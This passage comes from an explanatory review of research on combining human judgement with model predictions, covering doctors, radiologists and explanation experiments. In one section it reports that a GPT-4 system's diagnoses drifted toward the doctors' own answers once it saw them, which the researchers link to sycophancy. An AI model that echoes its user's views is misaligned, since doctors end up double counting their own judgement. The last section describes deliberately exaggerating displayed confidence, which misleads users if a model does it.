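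| | Prediction only | With SHAP | With SHAP and ILIV-SHAP highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-feature model | 5.96 (5.50 to 6.42) | 5.88 (5.47 to 6.28) | 6.94 (6.50 to 7.38) |
| Four-feature model | 6.33 (5.90 to 6.76) | 6.22 (5.71 to 6.72) | 5.31 (4.80 to 5.83) |

With the six-feature model, the highlights cut errors by about one percentage point more than SHAP alone (p = 0.002) or no explanation (p = 0.010). These p-values may overstate the certainty. Each participant judged 12 houses, but the p-values are close to those one gets by treating every judgment as independent.

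The evidence that ACIV identifies the more helpful model is weaker. Across all explanation conditions, errors fell by 6.24 points with the six-feature model and 5.96 with the four-feature model. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model with more complementary information helped more, but their significance test for this comparison gives p = 0.555. Without the highlights, the four-feature model helped slightly more. The extra information in the six-feature model seems to have helped only when highlights pointed participants to it.

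The improvement was also smallest of all when participants saw the highlights with the four-feature model. Perhaps the highlights drew attention to features that participants had already taken into account, since that model used no others. Guo and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because they built the complementary information into it by disguising two features.

### Radiologists' reports and fake videos

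Guo and colleagues also applied ACIV to existing data, starting with chest radiographs from a Boston teaching hospital. The outcome was heart dysfunction, as shown by two types of blood test. To represent the radiologists' decisions, they used software to label each written report "positive", "negative" or "uncertain". They trained five image models and compared them on 12,229 other images.

Every model added information to the radiologists' labels, worth at least 20% of the total value available from the labels and all five models together. The labels also added information to every model. VisionTransformer added slightly more than the other models. Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison for decision thresholds between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01, to check whether this lead depended on the payoffs, and VisionTransformer led at every threshold. If that result holds up, a hospital could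 prefer this model without first agreeing on how to weigh missed cases against false alarms.

However, a label with three possible values leaves out most of what is in a radiologist's report. The radiologists were also writing for clinical use, and nobody had asked them to predict these blood tests. So some of the information that the models seemed to add may already have been in the reports.

The second analysis used an experiment that Groh and colleagues published in 2022, in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes (fakes made with AI). Participants gave a probability, saw a model's prediction, and could then revise their answer. Their first answers carried about 15% of the total available information value, and the model's predictions carried about 65%. After participants saw the predictions, their answers carried only about 30%, much less than if they had copied the model.

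Guo and colleagues then used hand-labelled features of the videos to look for information that people had missed. A flickering face had a higher ACIV over people's first answers than over the model's predictions, so the model was already using more of that information than people were. An earlier paper, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), suggests designing explanations that direct people's attention to such signals. *ComplLLM* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a language model to find signals that complement existing decisions.

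For most features, ACIV hardly changed after people saw the model's predictions. Guo and colleagues infer from this that people relied on the predictions without processing the information in them. But if people had relied on them heavily, their answers should have contained far more than 30% of the available value. It seems more likely that many people gave the predictions too little weight or followed them on the wrong videos.

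### Does the expert know something the records don't contain?

ACIV can also measure what a person adds to a particular model. But a hospital deciding whether to automate a task may want to know whether its doctors have information that no model could extract from the recorded inputs. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) designed a statistical test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise*.

Suppose two patients have identical records, and the doctor admits one and sends the other home. If she has no information beyond the records, only luck determines whether she admitted the one who turned out to need it. The test pairs patients with identical or very similar records and swaps the two decisions in each pair with probability one half. The researchers repeat this many times and count how often the shuffled decisions contain fewer errors than the real ones. If that almost never happens, the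 doctors probably know something that is not in the records.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine inputs such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The doctors in the study admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% went on to have an adverse outcome, such as death or urgent treatment to stop the bleeding. Here is how their decisions compare with two simple rules:

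| | Correct decisions | Patients with an adverse outcome who were admitted | Other patients who were sent home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score was more accurate than the doctors, but the test still found that the doctors had information beyond the score's inputs. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2 (p < 0.001). In the other pairs, the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome, so a swap would have made no difference. Alur and colleagues mention that a doctor might ask about blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not among the nine inputs.

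The result applies only to models that use those nine inputs. A model with the full medical record might capture some of what the doctors knew. Admission itself may also have affected the recorded outcome, because only patients in hospital can receive urgent treatment there. Alur and colleagues think this problem is limited, because a separate specialist usually decides on the treatment and the data also count patients who were sent home and readmitted within 30 days.

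A hospital can know that its doctors have extra information without knowing how useful it is. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) divided the same patients into seven groups that simple decision trees could not usefully split further. The doctors' decisions still helped predict outcomes within these groups. But adding them to the group averages reduced the mean squared error on 724 held-out patients only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which was not a significant improvement.

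Alur and colleagues found that the doctors' judgement was most useful in one of the seven groups. A policy of consulting the doctor only for that group would automate 86% of decisions and admit 97.4% of the patients with adverse outcomes. It would also admit 53.6% of the other patients, whereas the doctors admitted 77.0%. They warn that the policy may not be acceptable in practice, because clinical guidelines call for catching at least 99% of adverse outcomes.

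Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, extended the method to images, where exact matches almost never occur. They look for groups of cases that are "indistinguishable" to a set of models, meaning that no model's predictions vary much with the true answers within the group. They tested eight models and three radiologists on detecting atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, in 500 chest X-rays. The radiologists were no better than the models overall. But in 148 cases where all eight models predicted atelectasis, the radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients who didn't have it.

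Alur and colleagues report that the radiologists outperformed every model on this group of patients, using a correlation measure that is zero for any model that always predicts atelectasis. The advantage looks smaller when measured by the number of correct answers. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had atelectasis, so the models were right on 106. Two of the radiologists were right on 107 and the third on 97.

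The radiologists' opinions could still help a doctor decide on treatment. When the first radiologist said yes, 79% of these patients had atelectasis, and when she said no, 49% did, so her opinion would be useful if the doctor's threshold for treatment lay between those two figures. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so any information they added was in the image, and the models had failed to use it. But the "true" answers came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, so habits of judgement that radiologists share could also look like extra information.

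### Where the estimates can go wrong

ACIV assumes that a person's decisions reveal all the information she uses, but a yes-or-no decision can hide much of it. A physician with a biopsy threshold of 50% makes the same decision whether she puts the risk at 5% or 45%. If a model separates those patients, it may get credit for information she already had. Asking her for a probability reduces this problem.

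ACIV can also be too low. In the two-coin example, someone who knows one result, H, needs the other, X, to work out whether the coins match. Before she sees X, she answers 50% every time, so her recorded answers contain no information about H. The ACIV of X is therefore zero, even though X would let her answer with certainty.

The person must also have made the decisions before seeing the model's output. Once doctors have been using a model for a year, their decisions partly reflect its advice, and its ACIV will look small even if they learned a lot from it. A hospital that wants to measure ACIV needs to collect independent judgements before it introduces the model, or ask doctors to record a judgement before they see each prediction.

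The result also depends on which predictors are used in the second step. When Guo and colleagues estimated the value of the information in the chest X-rays, with no human decisions as a baseline, they got 0.086 with linear regression, 0.108 with gradient boosting and 0.076 with a neural network. They prove that the error from poor calibration is at most twice the predictor's calibration error when payoffs range from 0 to 1. For gradient boosting, which had the best calibration, that limit is 0.052, or about half of its 0.108 estimate. Even a perfectly calibrated predictor could miss a pattern in the data, and the proof doesn't cover that error.

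Even an accurate ACIV describes what an ideal decision-maker would gain. Guo and colleagues compared it with actual improvements in data that Vodrahalli and colleagues had collected from 1,088 people, who answered questions before and after seeing a model's advice. Both columns are in units of squared error:

| Task | ACIV of the advice | Actual reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 |
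| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 |

Guo and colleagues say that ACIV predicts the improvement across these tasks, but it does so only roughly. People improved more than twice as much on the cities task as on the census task, even though the cities task had the lower ACIV. They achieved between 12% and 37% of the possible gain.

In the house-price experiment, the actual gains were larger than the ACIV. Participants who used the four-feature model reduced their errors by about 6 percentage points, compared with the model's ACIV of 2.00 points. This can happen because ACIV measures improvement over the best use anyone could make of the first guesses, not over the guesses themselves. If someone consistently guesses too high, an ideal decision-maker would already have corrected for that, but the person may need the model's prediction to notice the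 bias.

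## How people combine a model's output with what they know

An extra signal can never hurt an ideal decision-maker, but a real person may respond to it by changing her mind when she shouldn't. Amin and colleagues measure the resulting harm in the same units as the marginal value of the model's information, so it can be subtracted directly from that value.

### Marginal value minus a penalty

Their theorem starts with the expected loss of a person who makes the best possible use of her own information H, and compares it with her loss after she has also seen the model's signal A:

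loss alone − loss with the model = v(A | H) − E[L(δ*(H, A), δ̂(H, A))]

The left-hand side is the realised benefit of the model. On the right, v(A | H) is the marginal value, δ* is the ideal way of turning both signals into an answer, and δ̂ is the way the person actually does it. The last term is the behavioural penalty. Under squared loss, it is the average squared difference between the person's answer and the ideal one.

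The theorem covers Bregman losses, a family that includes squared loss and log loss. It doesn't hold in this form for payoffs that depend on a threshold, such as the biopsy scores. For those, one can still define a penalty as the payoff a person loses by departing from the ideal decision.

Whenever the penalty exceeds the marginal value, the person does worse with the model than without it. A more informative model won't necessarily fix this, because people may also misuse it more badly, as Amin and colleagues point out. However, the theorem assumes that the person uses her own information perfectly before she sees the model's output. Someone who doesn't could gain more than the marginal value, as participants in the house-price experiment may have done.

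### Counting the same test twice

Suppose 10% of a doctor's patients have a disease, and a test comes back positive six times as often in ill patients as in healthy ones. This factor of six is the test's likelihood ratio. To update on a positive result, the doctor multiplies the odds of disease by this ratio. The odds start at 1 to 9 and become 6 to 9, which is a probability of 40%.

Suppose a model uses the same test result as the doctor and also puts the risk at 40%. Its output gives her no new information, so her estimate should stay at 40%. If she treats only patients whose risk is above 50%, she should not treat this one.

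But she may mistake the model's report for a second, independent piece of evidence. The model's estimate rose from 10% to 40%, so she infers that its evidence must have a likelihood ratio of 6. She multiplies her odds by 6 again, gets 36 to 9, or 80%, and treats the patient.

If the test is positive in 60% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, then 150 of every 1,000 patients test positive, and 90 of those are healthy. The doctor treats all 150 when she should have treated none. Among these patients, her average squared error rises from 0.24 to 0.40. The model's marginal value is zero, so the whole increase of 0.16 is penalty. It equals (0.8 − 0.4)², as the theorem implies.

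This mistake is correlation neglect. It differs from over-reliance because the model's advice is correct and the doctor gives it no more weight than it would deserve by itself. If the model's 40% had come from a different test with independent errors, 80% would have been the right answer. A screen that displays only the number doesn't show the doctor which case applies.

### How much overlap is too much

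Most models share some of a doctor's evidence and add some of their own. To study these cases, Amin and colleagues imagine that a person and a model are both estimating a quantity Y from a large pool of small, equally reliable cues. Each of them sees some of the cues. The overlap λ is the share of the model's cues that the person already has:

λ = (cues that both have) / (all the model's cues)

The precision of a source, which is one divided by its variance, measures the source's strength. More cues give a higher precision. Let τ0 be the precision of what everyone knows in advance, τH that of the person's cues and τA that of the model's cues. Under squared loss, the person alone has an expected loss of 1/(τ0 + τH), and the model alone has 1/(τ0 + τA).

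The person in this theory knows exactly how reliable each source is. Her one mistake is to treat the model's cues as separate from her own. With the model, her expected loss is

1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ0 + τH + τA

The first term is what her loss would be if there really were no overlap, and the second is the cost of the overlap. Three thresholds follow from comparing these losses:

- τ_aug = (τ0 + τH)(2λ − 1). The model helps the person only if its precision is above this value. When λ is below one half, the value is negative, so every model helps.
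- τ_auto = [τH − 2λτ0 + √((τH − 2λτ0)² + 8λτH(τ0 + τH))] / 4λ. Above this precision, the model alone does better than the person with the model.
- λ̄ = 1/2 + τH / (2(τ0 + τH)). If the overlap is above this value, the person with the model never beats both the person alone and the model alone.

A model with an overlap below one half brings the person more new cues than repeated ones, which is why even a weak one helps her. The best arrangement depends on the overlap and changes as the model improves:

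| Overlap | What gives the lowest loss as the model's precision rises from zero |
|---|---|
| Low (λ below 1/2) | The person with the model, then the model alone above τ_auto |
| Intermediate (λ between 1/2 and λ̄) | The person alone, then the person with the model above τ_aug, then the model alone above τ_auto |
| High (λ above λ̄) | The person alone, then the model alone above τH |

Take an intermediate case in which two thirds of the model's cues are ones the person already has, and τ0 and τH are both 1. The formulas give a τ_aug of about 0.67 and a τ_auto of about 1.11. These are the expected losses for a weak, a middling and a strong model:

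| Model's precision τA | Person alone | Model alone | Person who neglects the overlap | Ideal combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.510 | 0.491 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.462 | 0.427 |

In the middle row, the marginal value is 0.038 and the penalty is 0.026, which leaves a benefit of 0.012. The weak model's output also contains useful information, but the person would do better without seeing it. With the strong model, she does better than she would alone but worse than the model would alone.

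Amin and colleagues conclude that if models keep improving and people don't get better at using them, automation will eventually outperform a person who uses the model. In the example, this happens when the model has about 74% of the person's cues. She still has information that the model lacks, but her double counting does more harm than that information does good. Automation would never outperform someone who combined the two sources ideally, so the result comes entirely from the double counting. Training or a better interface that reduced correlation neglect would raise the threshold.

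The word "eventually" depends on some assumptions. In the theory, a better model draws more cues at random from a fixed pool of accessible information, such as medical records, which keeps λ roughly constant across model generations. But that pool may run out. If much of what the doctor knows comes from examining the patient, a model that reads only records might never reach τ_auto. A new kind of sensor or a change in what doctors pay attention to would also alter λ. Amin and colleagues leave measuring λ in real settings to future work, so it is not yet known which row of the table applies to a given hospital department.

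### Radiologists with and without a model

Experiments can test whether professionals make this mistake. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays. The trial ran from January to May 2022, according to one of its two registrations, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023).

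The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the model's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The model, CheXpert, was an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, and it made its predictions from the patient's X-ray alone. Before starting, the radiologists read about the model's accuracy, looked at 50 examples of its output and had to pass a comprehension test.

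Radiologists differ a great deal in skill, so each one worked in all four experimental conditions. Most (159) diagnosed a new set of 15 patients in each condition. Another 33 diagnosed the same 60 patients in every condition, with at least two weeks between repeats so that they would forget the earlier cases. The remaining 35 diagnosed 50 patients first without the model and then with it. To determine the correct answers, Agarwal and colleagues averaged the probabilities given by five experienced chest radiologists and counted a medical condition as present if the average was above 50%.

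The model had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A formula that combined the radiologists' reports with the model's predictions had an AUC of 0.88, so the two sources complemented each other.

In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, the gap between radiologists' probabilities and a model's shrank by 18.3% when the radiologists saw the model's predictions. But on average their answers came no closer to the experts' diagnoses, and they took about 4% longer. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4.0%. Agarwal and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the first version (2023) that predictions did not help uniformly. In the 2026 version they state more plainly that predictions did not improve performance on average.

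This average combines effects in opposite directions. Radiologists did better with the model when its predicted probability of a condition was close to zero, and worse when that probability was in the middle of the range. They also did better with it when they had been unsure, and worse when they had been confident that nothing was wrong. An ideal decision-maker wouldn't do worse with the model, on average, in any of these groups of cases.

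To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used the cases that the same person had judged both with and without the model. They fitted a rule for how she forms her final opinion:

log odds with the model = b × (log of the likelihood ratio of the model's prediction) + d × (log odds without the model)

For an ideal decision-maker, b and d are both 1, and the likelihood ratio counts only what the prediction adds to what she already knows. The researchers compared this with a version in which the radiologist calculates the likelihood ratio as if the model's evidence were independent of hers. The independent version fitted the data much better, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the model's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight and ignored its overlap with their own.

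Underweighting the model reduces the harm from double counting but doesn't eliminate it. With the estimated weights, the doctor who has a positive test and a model that repeats it would go from 40% to about 53%. That is much less than 80%, but she would still treat the patient.

If d is 1, underweighting the model can't cause harm by itself. A radiologist who only underweights it moves her estimate in the right direction but not far enough, so an ideal decision-maker would also have changed any decision she changes. Ignoring the overlap is more dangerous because it can move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, a radiologist puts the risk at 50% because of a shadow on the X-ray, and the model predicts 30%. Since 30% is well above 10%, she may treat the prediction as further evidence of disease and raise her estimate. But her estimate already takes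 the shadow into account. If the model's prediction does too and is still only 30%, the shadow may be less worrying than she thought, and the right response may be to lower her estimate.

This pattern appears in the data. When the model's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average reported higher probabilities with it than without it, whereas an ideal decision-maker would have reported lower ones. Agarwal and colleagues also identified the cases in which ignoring the overlap should push a radiologist in the wrong direction. In these cases, seeing the prediction increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ideal use of the prediction would have reduced it by 0.085.

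The correct answers in this experiment are expert opinions rather than confirmed diagnoses, although the average effects were similar under several other definitions of a correct answer. The estimates of b and d deserve a little more caution, because the researchers did not preregister that analysis. These estimates also describe the typical radiologist, but individuals differed, and 48% improved with the model.

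The theory of overlap described above doesn't quite fit these radiologists, because it assumes that people give the model full weight. Someone who gives it a quarter of that weight double counts less of what she already knew, but also uses less of the model's new information. The practical conclusion is still similar. Agarwal and colleagues worked out who should handle each case, accounting for the cost of radiologists' time, and found that most cases should go to either the radiologist alone or the model alone. Few should go to a radiologist who sees the model's predictions, though the number would be much larger if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

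### Explanations make advice more persuasive

An explanation could in principle reduce correlation neglect, because a doctor who learns that the model relied on the shadow would know that she had already counted it. Researchers have more often hoped that explanations would help people notice when a model is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) examined earlier experiments that seemed to support this hope and found that almost all had used a model much more accurate than the participants. In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with the help of a model and its explanations, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. When a model is that much more accurate than people, anything that persuades them to follow it will seem to help, even if it doesn't help them notice the model's mistakes.

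Bansal and colleagues selected examples on which the model was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. All participants saw the model's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw highlighted words or written reasons, some of which came from human experts.

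In every condition, participants with the model did better than either the participants or the model alone, so complementarity is possible. But showing explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the model's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

This is probably because most of these explanations served as arguments for the model's answer. In a pilot study with a simple classifier (logistic regression), the researchers also highlighted the words that supported the opposite answer. This made participants less inclined to accept wrong recommendations but did not improve results overall. In the main study, they showed evidence for both answers only when the model was unsure, which did not significantly improve accuracy either.

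In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they made a first choice, saw a model's suggestion and then made a final choice. The researchers had set the model's accuracy at 73%. Participants were right 65.5% of the time at first and 72.3% after seeing the suggestion, about as often as the model alone.

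When the model disagreed with them, participants changed their minds in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% of the cases where it was wrong. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not very well. The format of the explanation made a large difference for people with no previous experience of AI:

| Participants who saw a text explanation | Switched when the model was right | Switched when the model was wrong |
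|---|---|---|
| No experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Some experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

Text explanations persuaded inexperienced participants almost equally well whether the answer they supported was right or wrong. This comparison is exploratory, and some of the differences between formats may have another cause, because participants who saw text or bar charts took part in a later round and with a different model than those who saw highlighting or no explanation.

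Spillner and colleagues also had reason to doubt that participants read the explanations. In one case they hid in the explanation an instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of those tested missed it. The model agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, and participants generally spent only about half as long on a suggestion that agreed with them. But someone who may be double counting most needs to read the explanation when the model agrees with her, to find out whether its suggestion rests on new evidence.

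### The average over many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The search covered January 2020 to June 2023, according to the abstract reprinted by the Living Library. On average, the combination did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Martech Zone, a marketing site, reports an effect size of Hedges' g = −0.23, meaning the combination scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower.

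The analysis compares each combination with the better of the person and the model, so the same article is wrong to introduce the finding as showing that combinations do worse than either people or AI alone. If a person scores 60, a model scores 90 and the person with the model scores 80, the analysis counts the result as a loss even though the person did much better with the model's help. A hospital legally required to have a doctor decide would care more about the improvement from 60 to 80, while one free to automate would care about the 10 points it loses by keeping the doctor.

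MIT Sloan, where the research took place, reports that combinations of people and AI were more likely to succeed when the people were better than the AI at the task and when the task was to create content. It makes sense that relative skill matters. If a model is right much more often than a person, most of her disagreements with it are her own errors, so overruling it usually makes her decision worse. If she is better than the model, she can keep her own answer most of the time and take the model's advice only where it is convincing.

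All of these experiments were published before mid-2023, so the average is weak evidence about people working with current systems. It also combines very different tasks and participants, so a value of −0.23 is compatible with some arrangements working well and others doing harm.

### Who should go first

A clinic can change how doctors use a model without changing the model itself, for example by choosing whether they see the model's output before or after they form their own opinion. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 doctors in the United States, nearly all of them specialists in internal medicine, who took part between December 2024 and January 2025.

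The system was a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had given instructions but not retrained. GPT-4 is a language model, so it produces written diagnoses and reasons, whereas a supervised classifier would give a score. For each written case, the system listed five possible diagnoses and suggested next steps. It could also write a synthesis that showed where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor and criticised each diagnosis. The synthesis appeared automatically for the group of doctors who gave their own opinion first and was optional for the other group.

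Two other doctors, who did not know where each answer came from, graded the answers on a 19-point scale:

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Model second: doctor answers, then sees the model's opinion | 82% |
| Model first: doctor sees the model's opinion, then answers | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Both groups scored significantly higher than doctors with conventional resources. The two groups differed by about 3 points, which was not significant (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). But the group that used the model first scored 8.9 points higher than the other on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient (p = 0.026). Neither group outscored the model alone. Everett and colleagues give the model's accuracy as 90% in their abstract, apparently because they used the median there instead of the average.

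The improvement over the 75% baseline is a little hard to interpret. The baseline comes from the first answers of the doctors in the model-second group, before they saw the model's opinion. When they revised their answers, they had both the model's help and a second look at the case, and the trial had no group that got only the second look. After the revisions, these doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

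The researchers credit the gains to the collaborative design, since an earlier trial with the same cases and the ordinary version of GPT-4 had found no significant improvement. That explanation is plausible, but the doctors in the two trials also differed in their experience with AI. In the earlier trial, 32% of participants had never used generative AI, compared with about 8% in the new one. Because both groups could see the synthesis, the trial can't show how much it contributed.

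The most useful finding for the question of overlap came from a later look at 58 of the cases. In the model-second group, doctors pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently, but its opinion drifted towards the doctor's:

| | Model had not seen the doctor's answers | Model had seen them |
|---|---|---|
| All three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's list | 3% | 48% |
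| All of the doctor's next steps appeared in the model's list | 24% | 52% |

Each group had only 29 cases, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, but the difference is large. Everett and colleagues connect it with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. The doctor's own opinion has become part of the model's input, which creates a new source of overlap. If she treats the model's agreement as independent support, she is counting her own judgement twice.

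Deciding before seeing the model's output still has advantages. The model can't influence the doctor's initial judgement, and the clinic gets the record of independent decisions it needs to measure what the model adds. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that made people think before accepting advice, including one that asked for their own decision first, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Participants liked those designs less. Deciding first may also lead people to rely on the model too little. In the study of student dropouts, people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it, whether or not the model was right.

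A clinic can keep these advantages and avoid the drift by running the model without the doctor's answer and showing her the result only after she has recorded her own. An image classifier whose only input is the scan already runs without the doctor's answer. With a language model, the clinic would have to run the analysis in a separate session, because telling the model to disregard what the doctor had written was not enough in this trial.

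## Training and adjusting models for the person's decision

Besides choosing when a doctor sees a model's output, a hospital can ask the developer for a different output. The aim is still a low expected loss from the doctor's final decisions, but that loss depends on δ, the way she combines her own information with the model's signal, and nobody knows δ. Researchers have therefore replaced δ with an assumption about how people use advice, or with a model of behaviour fitted to data, and then trained the predictive model or adjusted its output accordingly.

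### Accept the advice or solve the case

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, make a very simple assumption about δ. The person sees the model's answer and its confidence. She either accepts the answer without further thought, or ignores it and solves the case herself, which takes effort. The payoffs are:

| | Final decision correct | Final decision wrong |
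|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Here β is the cost of a mistake and λ is the cost of the effort. Suppose the person is right with probability a whenever she solves a case, and takes the model's confidence q at face value. Accepting then has an expected payoff of q − (1 − q)β, and solving has one of a − (1 − a)β − λ. She should accept when

q ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

In the main experiment, a and β are 1 and λ is 0.5. The person therefore never makes a mistake, solving a case herself always yields 0.5, and she accepts any of the model's answers with a confidence of at least 75%.

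A small example shows why log loss is a poor guide for such a person. Two calibrated models answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Model C's confidence is 70% on every question. Model D's confidence is 90% on 20 questions and 50% on the other 80.

| | Correct answers | Average log loss | Average payoff with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 70 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Model D | 58 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Model C never reaches 75%, so the person solves everything herself. With Model D she accepts 20 answers, which score 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, and solves the rest. Log loss favours Model C because Model C does better than a coin toss on the other 80 questions, but the person solves those herself whichever model she has. A simple model, such as a linear classifier, may have to give up accuracy on some cases to gain it on others, and log loss takes no account of which cases the person will solve anyway.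 The conflict between lowering log loss and giving useful advice disappears for a model flexible enough to reach the true conditional probability in every case.

Bansal and colleagues replaced log loss with a formula for the team's expected utility on each case. If p is the probability that the model gave to the true answer, the utility is

- (1 + β)p − β, if the model's confidence reaches the threshold
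- (1 + β)a − β − λ, if it doesn't

The second expression is a constant, so improving the model on a case does not change the formula's value until the model's confidence reaches the threshold. A new model starts with low confidence on almost every case, so small changes to its parameters had no effect and training could not begin. The researchers therefore started from models they had already trained with log loss.

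They tested logistic regression and a small neural network on two artificial datasets and four real ones. The table gives results for logistic regression, averaged over 50 random splits of the data. Each cell shows the value after training on log loss, then the value after training on the formula. The last column scores accepted answers by whether they were right.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the model | Utility by the formula | Actual average payoff |
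|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (FICO) | 72.9% → 48.2% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| German credit | 75.4% → 73.9% | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Recidivism | 66.9% → 49.9% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Deaths in hospital (MIMIC) | 88.1% → 87.7% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| Artificial ("Scenario1") | 85.8% → 69.3% | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |

According to the formula, the new training helped on four of these five datasets and did no harm on the fifth. But the actual payoff fell on all four real datasets, and did so with the neural network too.

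Bansal and colleagues describe this as a familiar mismatch between the quantity used in training and the quantity measured. A more specific explanation is that their formula can give overstated confidence a higher score. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right. Accepting it yields 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, whatever confidence the model displays. But if the model reports the true 80%, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = 0.36, which is lower than the 0.6 for reporting 100% or the 0.5 for reporting a confidence below the threshold. Log loss doesn't have this flaw, because it is lowest when the model reports the true probability.

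The flaw matters most in the credit-risk data, where the new training produced a model that was always unsure. The original model's actual payoff was 0.575, while a person alone scores 0.5, so the new training seems to have replaced a helpful model with one that leaves every decision to the person. Bansal and colleagues think this result may make sense, but they rely on the formula's score for the original model, which was only 0.487.

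A better formula might not have helped much on these datasets either. The researchers also reduced the real datasets to two features each and searched exhaustively for the linear classifier with the highest actual payoff. On new data, it beat log-loss training by 0.068 on Scenario1, but by no more than 0.007 on any real dataset.

By their own formula, the gains were smaller when the person was more accurate. On credit risk, the gain was 0.133 for a person who is right 80% of the time and 0.013 for one who is always right. On most datasets, the gain also shrank when mistakes were penalized more heavily (a higher β). At a β of 5, the person accepts the model's answer only when its confidence is at least 92%, and the gain on the hospital deaths dataset disappeared.

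The study had no human participants, and the imagined person never combines the model's evidence with her own. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that real users would combine the two. They also warn that their assumed policy could be dangerous in practice, because someone who accepts every confident answer no longer checks for unexpected failures.

### Exaggerating the model's confidence

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) studied how people actually use advice by collecting answers from 246 participants. Each participant worked on one of four tasks: naming the period of a painting, naming the US city in a photograph, spotting sarcasm in an online comment, or guessing a person's income level from census data. Every task had 32 questions, each with two possible answers. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding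 scale, saw the advice marked on the same scale, and could then move their own mark.

The researchers produced the "AI" advice by averaging earlier participants' answers, not by training a model. This advice was roughly calibrated and generally more confident on easy questions.

Participants moved their mark about half the time. The researchers fitted one small neural network to predict whether a person would move it and another to predict how far. The inputs included the first answer, the advice and the person's age and sex. They then looked for a way to distort the displayed confidence that would improve the predicted final answers:

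displayed log odds = k × (original log odds) + m

The log odds are those of the answer the advice favours, and neither k nor m can be negative, so the distortion never changes which answer the advice recommends. With k at 1 and m at 0, the confidence stays the same. With both at 1, a confidence of 60% becomes 80%, and the displayed confidence is never below 73%. The fitted m was large, so even weak advice looked fairly confident.

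In a new trial, the researchers recruited 50 people in the United States for each task and randomly showed them either the original advice or the distorted version. The distorted advice led to more accurate final answers on nearly all the tasks. When the researchers repeated two of the tasks with British participants, the distorted advice raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The improvement across both countries was significant (p = 0.009).

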